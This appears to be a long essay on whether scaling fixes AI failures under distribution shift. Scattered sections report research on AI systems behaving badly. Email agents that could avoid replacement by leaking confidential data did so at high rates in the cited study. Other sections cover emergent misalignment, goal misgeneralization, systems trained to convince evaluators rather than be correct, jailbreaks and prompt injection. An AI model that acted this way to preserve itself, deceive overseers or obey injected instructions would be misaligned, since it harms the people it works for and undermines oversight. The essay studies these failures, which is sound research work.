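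The results for size look bad for scaling at first. When the spacing was unfamiliar, with or without an unfamiliar starting pattern, mean ShiftDamage was 4.22 for the small pretrained models and 6.28 for the large ones. Models trained from scratch had the lowest mean, at 3.24. But a ratio can rise while a model improves, as these invented errors show:

| Invented model | Familiar error | Error after the shift | ShiftDamage |
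|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.20 | 0.60 | 3 |
| Large | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4 |

The large model is better in both conditions, and its ShiftDamage is higher only because it improved more on familiar data. Chu and colleagues interpret their result similarly, as a sign that gains on familiar conditions carry over unevenly.

Very small familiar errors also inflate the mean ShiftDamage. Suppose a model's error rises from 0.01 to 0.10 on one process and from 0.40 to 0.60 on another. The ratios are 10 and 1.5, and their mean is 5.75, but the average error rose by a factor of only 1.7. Something similar probably happened in the study. The typical familiar error on one process, the spread of a population, was 0.011, and that process was among the most sensitive to frame spacing. The mean ShiftDamage for unfamiliar spacing was 4.8, far above the median of 1.9.

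Absolute errors are more informative about whether size helps, and by that measure it helped more often than not, but not reliably. Averaged over all 25 conditions, the large version had the lowest error in 23 of the 40 combinations of design and process. But error fell at every step from small to medium to large in only 45% of the combinations, and a quarter of the medium and large models did worse than their small counterparts. On the spread of a population, the large version of one design had 2.6 times the error of its small version.

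More varied training data had a similar effect. Weighting the training mixture towards complex rather than simple conditions reduced average error from 0.240 to 0.224 in familiar conditions and from 0.436 to 0.424 when the frame spacing was unfamiliar. But mean ShiftDamage for unfamiliar spacing rose from 4.33 to 4.98. Both mixtures contained the same amount of data, so the experiment did not test the effect of quantity.

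These are specialised forecasting models, and the study did not include the leading general-purpose systems. The study gives good evidence that making a model of this type larger doesn't reliably prepare it for a new time scale. Chu and colleagues recommend research on how models represent physical knowledge, which scaling alone would not provide. If that research succeeded, it would produce a better physics forecaster on both familiar and unfamiliar problems. Work on a failure that persisted in larger models would then have made AI more capable, at least in this field.

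### Detectors of machine-written text

Text detectors provide a newer example of a gap that more data didn't close. In July 2026, Shen, Wang and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a fairly small language model, to tell human writing from machine writing (*Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*). With ordinary training, it matched or beat most of the specialised detectors that the creators of four benchmarks had proposed or recommended, much as ordinary training had matched special algorithms for images.

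The researchers set each detector to wrongly flag 1% of human texts, because a false accusation can be harmful. A detector trained on reviews of scientific papers then caught 99.9% of the machine-written reviews in its own benchmark, but only 3.4% of the machine-written texts in a collection with more varied topics. Training on several benchmarks together helped, but detectors still performed far worse on a new benchmark than on the ones used in training.

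A common summary score, AUROC, could conceal this. One detector scored 0.920 on an unfamiliar benchmark, meaning it usually ranked machine-written texts above human ones, yet it caught only 4.2% of the machine-written texts at the 1% setting. Shen and colleagues held out one topic at a time and found that detectors rated much of the human writing on the new topic as almost certainly machine-written. To avoid flagging that writing, a user would have to set the threshold so high that the detector missed most machine-written text.

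A little data from the new source improved accuracy much more than extra data from old ones. On one benchmark, additional training on examples from unfamiliar topics raised accuracy on those topics from 72.7% to 91.5%. Two adaptation methods also recovered part of the lost accuracy. This kind of robustness work is largely separate from general capability, since teaching a detector to recognise human writing on a new subject doesn't help it do anything else.

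But the study provides little evidence about scale. RoBERTa was released in 2019, and the two versions tested had 125 million and 355 million parameters. A much larger model trained on extensive text about every topic might not mistake unfamiliar human writing for machine writing.

### Chain-of-thought reasoning on letter puzzles

Language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) examined whether these steps reflect a general ability to reason or imitate patterns from training. Nobody can inspect everything a commercial model was trained on, so the researchers trained small models from scratch on artificial puzzles and controlled exactly what was in each model's training data.

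The puzzles apply simple operations to strings of letters. One operation replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places later in the alphabet, so moving CARD forward 13 places gives PNEQ. Another changes the letters' positions in the string, so moving each letter of PNEQ one position to the right, with the last letter going to the front, gives QPNE. The models learned some operations and combinations of them, with the steps written out. The tests then used new combinations, strings of a different length or questions in a different format.

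The models did well on puzzles like those in training, but much worse as the puzzles became less similar. They sometimes wrote plausible steps and then gave a wrong answer. A small amount of extra training on the new kind of puzzle quickly restored performance. The paper concluded that chain-of-thought reasoning works on problems similar to the training data and fails on others.

The main objection is that the experiment left out what might make large models general. Training on only a few letter operations doesn't push a model to learn that operations can be combined freely. A commercial model is trained on programs, proofs, recipes and instructions that combine familiar parts in millions of ways, then trained further with rewards for reaching correct answers by many different routes. The tiny models are therefore a fair test of the training procedure on narrow data, but a poor guide to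 its results on broad data. The researchers did vary model size, but making a model larger doesn't add variety to its training data.

If an operation never appeared in training and nothing in the puzzle explains it, a person would fail too. New combinations of familiar operations are a better test. But the result dates from 2025 and concerns models far smaller than those in use, so testing current models on unfamiliar tasks is a more direct way to find out whether larger models still fail.

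### Adversarial inputs

Among the models in *Safetywashing*, resistance to jailbreaks and adaptive attacks did not simply rise with capability. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2025) tested this more directly by attacking models of many sizes from the same families. Without robustness training, larger models were not consistently harder to fool. Attacks succeeded more often when the attacker used more computation, even against models trained to resist them.

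Size helped once the developers used adversarial training. Larger models needed fewer adversarial examples to learn the same resistance, though each example required more computation. Attackers still had the advantage at the sizes tested, but the trends suggested that defenders might eventually gain it by adversarially training very large models. That forecast is uncertain because the models tested were all open models, much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

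A system can perform far above the human level on ordinary inputs and still make serious mistakes on inputs chosen by an adversary. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) trained a program to exploit KataGo, which plays Go better than any human. The program won most of its games against KataGo by steering it into unusual positions that it misjudged, even though amateurs could easily beat the program. KataGo plays only Go and is not a large language model, so the result doesn't show how current general systems would behave.

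Vulnerability to adversarial examples is therefore the best-supported case of a failure that ordinary scaling doesn't fix. Adversarial training also counts against premise 3, because it often doesn't improve ordinary accuracy.

### The ARC-AGI-3 record

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from ARC-AGI-3, a successor to the coloured-grid puzzles described earlier that is designed to measure how systems cope with novelty. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, describes hundreds of handmade games with no instructions, rules or stated goals. A player has to try actions, work out what they do, guess what counts as winning and plan how to get there. Humans can solve all of the games.

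When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1%, The Decoder reported. The best score in the April revision of the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (Henry, Wexler and colleagues, 2026), was 0.50%. By late July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the same standard harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that shows the model the state of the game, passes on its moves and determines what it can remember.

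Astra also scored 99.9% using a second harness, called Provider Adapter, and many people compared this score with the earlier results despite the different harness. In the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations so that they still fit in the model's context window.

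| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better in the second harness with its reasoning effort set to none than in the first at maximum effort. The harness can also change an older model's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations had tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score without changing the model. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% therefore mixes two tests.

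The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% is the fair measure of how much the models improved in six months. The 99.9% score still indicates what a finished product could do, because a company selling an agent has no reason to erase the agent's reasoning after every move. In that harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels, so it was not winning by trying every possible action. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people even after they could solve the games.

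Newer results suggest that Astra was not an isolated case. ARC Prize's *Results* had the following scores by late November 2026:

| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (November) | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Inkling 2 Small (November) | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
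| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (October) | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (October) | 89.0% | 61.3% | 2.82% |

The list doesn't label the harness, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* uses both, so these figures should not be compared with the 62.7%. The harness may also explain some of the large gap between the top and bottom rows. Still, Inkling 2 Small is almost as good as the leaders on the oldest puzzles but can barely play the new games, so a reader who saw only its score on the old puzzles would greatly overestimate how well it handles novelty.

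This record weakens the claim of persistent failure, because it shows that a very low score on unfamiliar tasks can be temporary and doesn't establish a permanent limit. The most capable models also did best, as premise 1 predicts. But the games test only a limited kind of novelty. ARC Prize notes that their rules are deterministic and their goals closed-ended, unlike much of the real world, and doesn't claim that Astra has general human-level intelligence. None of the games includes an adversary who studies the model, and none changes the right answer to a familiar question without giving the player a chance to find out.

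The test was also less novel by September. The scored games are kept hidden, which prevents models from memorising them, but the format had been public for six months and developers could practise on 25 released games. Such practice has limits. ARC Prize relayed a comment from one entrant in the accompanying open competition, who found that checks on the public games did not reliably predict the score on hidden ones.

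The scores don't show what caused the improvement. Larger models, training on game-like tasks, better memory, and methods that grew out of robustness research could all have contributed. The evidence therefore supports premise 1 much more than premise 2.

### Agents as a remedy for distribution shift

In a May 2026 position paper, *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues argue that robustness methods are based on the mistaken assumption that the right response to a shift is always to adjust the model. Sometimes a system should instead look something up, use a calculator, divide the problem into parts or ask a person.

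They call a system agentic only if it meets four conditions:

1. It diagnoses whether an input is unfamiliar, and in what way.
2. It uses the diagnosis to choose between strategies, at least one of which updates the model's parameters and at least one of which doesn't.
3. At least one strategy uses something outside the model.
4. It checks its output and tries again if the check fails.

By this definition, a system that always searches the web before answering is not agentic, because it never chooses whether to search. Many well-known agents don't qualify either, as the paper acknowledges.

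The central argument is that adjusting parameters has a ceiling. Let $\Theta$ be the set of parameter settings that developers could reach by any practical adjustment. An input $x$ is within reach if at least one of those settings brings the expected error on it down to a tolerance $\varepsilon$:

$$\mathcal{R}_\varepsilon(\Theta) = \{x : \text{some } \theta' \in \Theta \text{ has expected error at most } \varepsilon \text{ on } x\}$$

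Wang and colleagues say that two kinds of input are always out of a model's reach. One needs information that the model doesn't have and can't derive from its inputs, such as details of an event after its training. The other needs exact computation that no practical setting can carry out, such as multiplying very long numbers. Adding outside resources extends the system's reach to whatever inputs those resources can handle.

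That last step is true by definition, and the paper calls it tautological. The more interesting question is whether the two kinds of input are really out of reach. For any single question with a fixed answer, some setting of the parameters produces that answer, even if only by answering "Inter Miami" to every question. The difficulty is finding that setting without knowing the answer, so the first kind reflects a lack of information. A person who hasn't read the news has the same limitation, and retraining on newer text would remove it for any particular event.

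The arithmetic case depends on what counts as adjusting the model. The paper cites a 2023 study of failures on multi-step problems, which predates current models. It also lists writing out intermediate steps among the agentic strategies. A model trained to do long multiplication step by step might get the right answer without a calculator, and it is unclear whether that would mean the model had exceeded the ceiling or that there was no ceiling.

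Wang and colleagues accept that scaling improves many kinds of behaviour after a shift, but they reject the objection that it will solve the problem. They argue that it brings diminishing returns on the failures that matter most, citing the fact that models still give confident false answers, and that it can't give a model knowledge of events it has no record of. The second point is sound, but the first would need measurements across current models, and the paper reports no experiments of its own.

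The proposal largely supports the claim that robustness research mainly advances capability. A system that can search for facts, use tools, divide up hard problems and check its work is better at ordinary tasks as well as unfamiliar ones. It would also need a capable model to choose the right strategy and to detect when a tool had returned nonsense. On this view, making the whole system more capable would fix many losses of competence, even without a larger model.

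Two of the strategies, declining to answer and passing an unfamiliar case to a person, make a system safer without enabling it to do anything new. Both depend on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection, one of the clearer exceptions to the claim that robustness research mainly makes AI systems more capable.

The other strategies can also give an adversary new ways to attack. Wang and colleagues concede that agents fail in new ways and mention prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a document that the system retrieves. A search tool helps a model answer questions about yesterday's news, but it also exposes the model to web pages written by attackers, which it wouldn't read if it answered from memory.

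## When the training data fit more than one rule

Many of the failures in the previous section shrank when developers used more capable models or added data from a neglected source. The best argument that some failures won't shrink this way is about what training examples can establish. It has four steps:

1. Two rules give the same answer on every training example.
2. They give different answers on some inputs after the shift.
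3. More data of the same kind gives no reason to prefer either rule, because both fit the new examples too.
4. The choice between them must therefore come from something other than these data.

Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits several theories and can't decide between them.

### Shapes and colours that always agree

Suppose a developer has 1,000 training pictures. Half show red circles with the label "A", and half show blue squares with the label "B". A model could sort them by shape or by colour, and either rule makes no errors. After the shift, some pictures show red squares or blue circles. If the developer meant the labels to describe shape, the errors are:

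| Share of pictures in which shape and colour conflict | Error of the shape rule | Error of the colour rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (training) | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 10% |
| 40% | 0% | 40% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

If the developer meant colour, the last two columns swap. Any answer to a red square is right under one reading and wrong under the other, so if a share $q$ of the pictures conflict, every possible model satisfies

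$$\text{error if shape was meant} + \text{error if colour was meant} \ge q$$

When $q$ is 40%, no model of any size can have an error below 20% under both readings.

Bayes' theorem shows why more pictures don't help. If $D$ stands for the training labels, then

$$\frac{P(\text{shape} \mid D)}{P(\text{colour} \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid \text{shape})}{P(D \mid \text{colour})} \times \frac{P(\text{shape})}{P(\text{colour})}$$

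Both rules predict every label perfectly, so the first ratio on the right is 1, whether there are a thousand pictures or a billion. Someone who thought the shape rule three times as likely as the colour rule before seeing the pictures should still think so afterwards.

The coloured digits from earlier sections were an easier problem, because colour and shape sometimes disagreed in training. When two cues agree in every training source, they are equally stable, so invariant risk minimization can't help either.

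### A coffee robot and a vase

Plaut applies the argument to a robot that learns to make coffee. During training, the work surface holds only mugs and ingredients, but in use, the robot finds a vase there. Breaking the vase could be bad, harmless or even desirable, and the training data are compatible with all three.

The robot's training contains no information about whether anyone would mind the breakage. Better vision or a better grasp of physics wouldn't provide it, even if they let the robot predict where every fragment would land, because the missing fact is about what people want.

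Plaut accepts that a developer could fix this example by adding vases to the training data. But he argues that nobody can cover every situation a general-purpose robot will meet, and that new situations keep arising after training.

The robot may not need to know the answer, though. If going around the vase takes two seconds and there is a 10% chance that the owner values the vase at $50, breaking it would cost the owner $5 on average, so an unsure robot should go around. Plaut recommends this sort of caution, along with asking for help. But a robot that avoided everything unfamiliar might never make the coffee, and even a cautious robot has to recognise that the vase might matter and have a harmless option.

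### Underspecification in trained models

The toy example assumes two rules that both fit the data perfectly, which rarely happens with real data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied a looser version in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could produce many different models that do about equally well on familiar data. To test for this, they trained the same network several times, changing only small details, usually the random seed, which sets things like the network's starting weights. They then checked whether models that scored nearly the same on familiar data still scored similarly after a shift.

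One of their medical examples was a model that detects diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage caused by diabetes, from photographs of the retina. They made ten versions that differed only in the random starting point for fine-tuning. On images from a type of camera absent from training, the versions' AUC scores varied more than on the standard test. Some extra variation was to be expected, because that camera supplied only 287 test examples, compared with 3,712 in the standard test. After allowing for sample size, the difference in spread was still statistically significant ($z = 2.47$, one-sided $p = 0.007$). Two of the versions were about equally well calibrated on every familiar camera but clearly different on the new one, which a clinic could not have learned by comparing them on the standard test.

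D'Amour and colleagues also ran the test on ordinary image classifiers, including a larger one called BiT that Google had pretrained on a much bigger collection of pictures. The table gives average accuracy, with the standard deviation between versions in brackets:

| Test | ResNet-50 (50 versions) | BiT (30 versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet pictures | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Heavily pixelated pictures | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
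| Pictures with very low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| ObjectNet (objects in unusual settings) | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The larger model was far more accurate after every shift, so scaling removed many of the errors. The differences between versions shrank for pixelated pictures but more than doubled for the other two shifts. The comparison isn't a clean test of scale, because the BiT versions all shared the same pretraining and a model that is right only 9% of the time has little room to vary. Both models are also small by current standards.

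The pneumonia detector's reliance on signs of the hospital raised its accuracy on familiar data. D'Amour and colleagues call this a structural failure, which is different from underspecification. When a task is merely underspecified, some model that does well on familiar data also does well after the shift, but training does not favor it over models that do well only on familiar data.

### Broader data

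The easiest step to attack is the third, because developers don't have to keep collecting data of the same kind. A single correctly labelled red square would rule out either shape or colour. If a share $p$ of a broader collection contains such conflicts, the chance that $n$ random pictures include none of them is

$$(1-p)^n$$

When $p$ is 0.1%, this is about 37% for 1,000 pictures and 0.005% for 10,000. Adding more pictures therefore helps a lot if conflicts are rare, but doesn't help if they never occur.

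D'Amour and colleagues illustrate the same point with a simulated epidemic. While nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate

$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}$$

where $\beta$ is how fast the disease spreads and $D$ is how many days a person stays infectious. Suppose the early data show a growth rate of 0.1 per day. This fits $\beta = 0.3$ with $D = 5$, and also $\beta = 0.15$ with $D = 20$. In the standard model they used, about 6% of the population would be infected at the peak in the first case and about 30% in the second. More precise counts from the early weeks would barely help. Later data would separate the two forecasts, and so would a study of how long patients stay infectious.

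Experiments with trained networks also support the objection. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) joined pictures of handwritten digits to photographs of cars and trucks, so that the digit and the vehicle always matched in training. On pictures where the two did not match, ordinary training (ERM) and two robustness methods did no better than guessing. As the researchers added more mismatched pictures to the training data, these methods caught up with the method Lee and colleagues had designed for the problem.

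However, a few exceptions are not always enough in practice. In the waterbird data used to test group DRO, the few waterbirds on land logically rule out sorting birds by background, but models trained the ordinary way still did poorly on the worst group. Perhaps a large network can memorise the exceptions and use the background for everything else.

Very broad training doesn't seem to make models detect ambiguity, either. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested language models on programming tasks whose descriptions allowed more than one reading. For 50.3% to 73.0% of the underspecified tasks from MBPP, a set of short programming problems, ten attempts by the same model produced programs that behaved indistinguishably. The programs followed one reading of the task, often not the intended one. Sampling several answers and looking for disagreement, a common way to detect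 ambiguity, therefore fails in these cases. Leaving out details did less harm on two benchmarks whose task descriptions include example inputs and outputs.

In these tasks, the request was ambiguous, not the training data, so the evidence is indirect. But it suggests that broad training gives a model strong default interpretations, which can be wrong.

### The preferences of the training process

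Another objection is that networks tend to learn some of the rules that fit the data more easily than others. If they favoured the intended rule, the ambiguity would be harmless in practice. This doesn't refute step 4, since the preference would still come from outside the data.

Larger models seem less arbitrary in what they learn. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much language models' predictions differed when only the random seed changed. Late in training, the larger models' predictions became more alike again, but the smaller models' never did. The models agreed less on rare words, for which they had less data, than on common ones.

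But models can all learn the same wrong rule. Lee and colleagues removed every exception from the waterbird data, so that the bird and the background matched in all training pictures. Ordinary training then averaged 7.0% accuracy on the worst group, with little variation between runs. If training had picked at random between classifying by bird and classifying by background, accuracy would have been high in some runs and low in others, so training was strongly biased toward the background.

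Language models can learn a different rule from the one specialists expect. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on harmful examples from one narrow area also gives malicious answers on unrelated subjects. Experts surveyed beforehand failed to predict this. The examples fit both a narrow rule (give harmful answers in this area) and a general one (give harmful answers everywhere). According to *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, models can learn the narrow rule, but the general one is more stable and more efficient.

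A post by the researchers, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, adds that the general rule fits the training data slightly better, even after accounting for how much the model's weights have to change. The researchers could keep a model to the narrow rule by adding a penalty, but when they removed the penalty and continued training, the model went back to the general rule.

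*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect much more fragile. At first, a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost immediately, but most of this came from a difference in the length of the responses in the training data. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly make the same model misaligned and then aligned again.

The two papers differ on how robust emergent misalignment is, but both give reasons not to rely on training to make a model learn the intended rule. Training can strongly favor an unwanted rule, and which rule it favors can depend on details that a developer would not think to check.

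### Preferences learned from human text

Pretraining on human text is a better answer to the vase example. A language model controlling a robot has been trained on many stories, complaints and insurance claims about broken things, which are good evidence that the robot's owner would mind a broken vase. This evidence comes from outside the coffee-making data. But developers add such text as they scale their models, so scaling in the broad sense might resolve many ambiguities of this kind.

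Li, Wichers and colleagues showed this happening in a controlled experiment in *Model Spec Midtraining* (May 2026). They trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter model to express the same cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. These preferences fit a general liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or no wider value at all. Before this training, one copy had trained on invented documents that attributed the preferences to affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to pro-American values.

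After training on the same cheese examples, the first copy preferred cheaper options in areas such as art and transport, and the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions. Models that trained on the documents but not the cheese examples picked up the values less strongly. So the documents determined which values the models learned from the examples, and training on the examples strengthened those values.

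Li and colleagues then tried a more realistic safety test. They placed models in the role of a company's email agent that learns it may be replaced and can prevent this by doing harm, such as by leaking confidential data. The fine-tuning examples were only short conversations. For one model with 32 billion parameters, the rate of harmful behaviour fell from 68% to 5% when the researchers trained it first on documents explaining the intended values and then on the conversations. Training on conversations that included written reasoning, without the documents, lowered the rate only to 48%. For a newer model of the same size, the rate fell from 54% to 7% with the documents and to 14% without them.

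One result seems to contradict step 3. With up to 80,000 fine-tuning examples that included reasoning, the newer model did about as well without the documents as with them, and both versions reached nearly zero harmful behaviour. But the reasoning in those examples indicates which rule the developer had in mind, as when a reply explains why an agent should accept being replaced. When the examples contained no reasoning, the version with the documents did better at every amount of data tested.

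Human text has limits as a source of preferences. A model can learn from it that people usually want to keep their vases, but not that this owner is about to throw this one away. Human text also contains many conflicting values, and the cheese experiment shows that a modest amount of extra text can change which of them a model adopts. A developer still has to choose that text or accept whichever values are most common on the web.

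### Learning several rules and asking which is right

*Diversify and Disambiguate* introduces DivDis, which learns several rules that fit the training data and then uses a few extra labels to choose between them.

1. A single network has two or more output layers, called heads. Each head learns to predict the training labels.
2. The network also receives unlabelled examples from the new setting. A penalty pushes the heads to make statistically independent predictions on these examples.
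3. The program finds the examples on which the heads disagree most, and a person labels a few of them.
4. The developer keeps the head that gets the most of these labels right.

If $f_i$ is one head's prediction, the quantity to minimize is

$$\sum_i L(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \ne j} I(f_i; f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i R(f_i)$$

$L$ is the error on the training labels. $I$ is the mutual information between two heads' predictions, which measures how much one reveals about the other. The optional term $R$ stops a head from giving the same answer to every new example, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the weight of each penalty.

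The shapes and colours show why the method asks for independence and not just disagreement. Suppose the unlabelled pictures contain equal numbers of red circles, red squares, blue circles and blue squares:

| Pair of heads | How often they disagree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Both use shape | 0% | 0.69 |
| One uses shape, the other gives the opposite answer | 100% | 0.69 |
| One uses shape, the other uses colour | 50% | 0 |

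Rewarding disagreement alone would favour the second pair, in which both heads depend only on shape. The independence penalty favours the third pair. A person then needs to label only one red square to show which head is right.

On the waterbird data without exceptions, the results were:

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary training | 60.5% | 7.0% |
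| Group DRO | 55.6% | 47.1% |
| DivDis | 87.6% | 82.4% |

DivDis had an advantage in this comparison because it used unlabelled pictures from the new setting and 16 extra labels. But the extra labels alone don't explain the gain. With just four extra labels, DivDis beat two other methods that used 128. And when Lee and colleagues separately trained two ordinary networks with different random seeds and used labels to pick the better one, worst-group accuracy was only 36.0%. Neither network had learned to use the bird instead of the background.

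The benefit was smaller in a medical test. Many X-rays of people with a collapsed lung show a drain that doctors inserted to treat it, so a model can learn to detect the drain instead. For patients without a drain, who still need a diagnosis, DivDis raised AUC from 0.717 to 0.737.

DivDis needs unlabelled examples in which the cues conflict, and enough heads to cover the rules that matter. It also did poorly on the standard hair-colour task, scoring 55.0% on the worst group, while a rival method scored 81.1% when researchers could tune it using group labels. For the coffee robot, DivDis would need observations of work surfaces with vases on them. The robot might collect these in its owner's kitchen and then ask about them, but someone would have to make sure it asked before it broke anything.

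A newer approach needs no examples from the new setting. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* describes how to find directions in a language model's internal activity that correspond to unwanted concepts, and remove them during fine-tuning so that the model has to learn a different rule. In an earlier version, *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (2025), Casademunt and colleagues completely removed a model's reliance on gender in one task. In another task, where the model had to answer one question and ignore a second, the method worked in 10 of 16 cases. The method depends on a person recognising the unwanted concept among those the model uses, so here too the choice between rules comes from outside the training data.

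### Capability, safety or both

Much of this work looks like safety by the measures used in the safety-capabilities balance. If two rules are equally accurate on familiar data, choosing the one that works better on unfamiliar data leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged, so nearly all of the improvement is separate from general capability. D'Amour and colleagues describe a model that predicts kidney injury from hospital records. It relied partly on the time of day when staff ordered tests, which differs between hospitals. A version trained without the timestamps did just as well on the standard test. Results like this count against premise 3, that little of what robustness research yields is separate from general capability.

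The answer changes if capability includes performance after the shift. On tumour slides from a new hospital, DivDis reached 90.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the best other method that used unlabelled data.

Resolving an ambiguity about the world, such as which marks on a slide indicate a tumour, makes a system more competent, but resolving one about what people want may give it no new ability. For example, a robot that learns to avoid breaking a vase while making coffee does less damage but is no better at making coffee.

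General methods for handling ambiguity are harder to classify. A programming assistant that noticed when a request was unclear and asked a question would write the intended program more often, making it more useful for everyday work. The documents used by Li and colleagues let models reach a similar level of safety with 10 to 60 times less fine-tuning data. A company could probably use the same technique to give a model any other character at lower cost.

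## Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A coffee robot might break a vase because its arm slipped, or because it skillfully swept everything off the counter to reach the mugs. Better arm control would prevent the slip, but in the second case it would only help the robot clear the counter faster.

Some safety researchers describe robustness with two axes, one for how well a system's abilities survive a distribution shift and one for how well its goal does. In capability misgeneralization, the system becomes incompetent after the shift, while in goal misgeneralization it stays competent but pursues a goal nobody intended. An ordinary robustness score counts both as failures without distinguishing them, because it measures only how well the task went. On the two-axis view, more robustness can be bad, since a system with the wrong goal might do less harm if the new situation confused it completely.

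### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) defined this failure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* for agents trained by reinforcement learning, which strengthens actions that earn reward. In goal misgeneralization, the agent still acts capably after the distribution shift but earns little reward because it appears to be maximizing a different reward.

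The hard part is deciding what counts as acting capably. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that a system took:

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The left sum is the probability of the path if the system pursues some goal $R$, averaged over possible goals with weights $\eta(R)$. The right sum is its probability if the system is a "device" $d$, which moves by a fixed rule and has no goal. A system misgeneralizes its goal if its reward is low after the shift and $p_{\text{agt}}$ exceeds $p_{\text{dev}}$ on average.

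They checked this on a small grid where each accessible square was a possible goal, using four types of path. Lower numbers in the middle columns mean that the explanation fits better:

| Path | $-\log p_{\text{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\text{dev}}$ | Probability of a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in the training layout | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to where the goal used to be | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
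| Gets stuck when the start moves | 72 | 69 | 0.07 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method correctly distinguishes the path that heads for the old location from the one that gets stuck. But it requires a list of possible goals with sensible weights. Langosco and colleagues concede that such a list is hard to provide and that the calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments.

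Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give a definition that applies to any learning system. A model is capable of a task if it needs only a little tuning to do it well, compared with learning it from scratch. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it already does that task well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization then requires three things in the new setting:

1. The model is capable of the intended goal.
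2. Its behaviour is not consistent with that goal.
3. Its behaviour is consistent with some other goal.

Langosco and colleagues' definition has no counterpart to the first condition. Suppose a robot learns to fetch red cups in daylight, and at night, when its camera can't show colours, it efficiently fetches any cup. The robot has misgeneralized its goal by Langosco and colleagues' definition, because it looks goal-directed and earns little reward. But it has lost a capability by Shah and colleagues' definition, because no quick tuning would let it see red in the dark.

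Neither definition requires the system to want anything or to represent a goal explicitly. Both also assume that the training feedback was correct. If it wasn't, the problem is misspecification. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of feedback that made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, but did not make the answers correct more often.

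### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game with levels generated by a program. The agent starts on the left, jumps over obstacles and avoids enemies. Its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues always put the coin at the right-hand end during training, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When they then moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still jumping and dodging well.

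Moving right and getting the coin had earned the same reward in training, and moving right was apparently easier to learn. To see how much the coin mattered, the researchers worked out how often an agent would hit an invisible coin by accident. Their agent hit the coin more often than that, so it wasn't completely indifferent to it. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, making the coin invisible hardly changed the agent's reward.

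The agent had two parts, an actor that chose the moves and a critic that estimated future reward during training. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to those values. Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the actor kept running right and went through the wall all 114 times the agent reached it. The two parts had therefore learned different wrong goals, "reach the wall" for the critic and "move right" for the actor. A developer who inspected only the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

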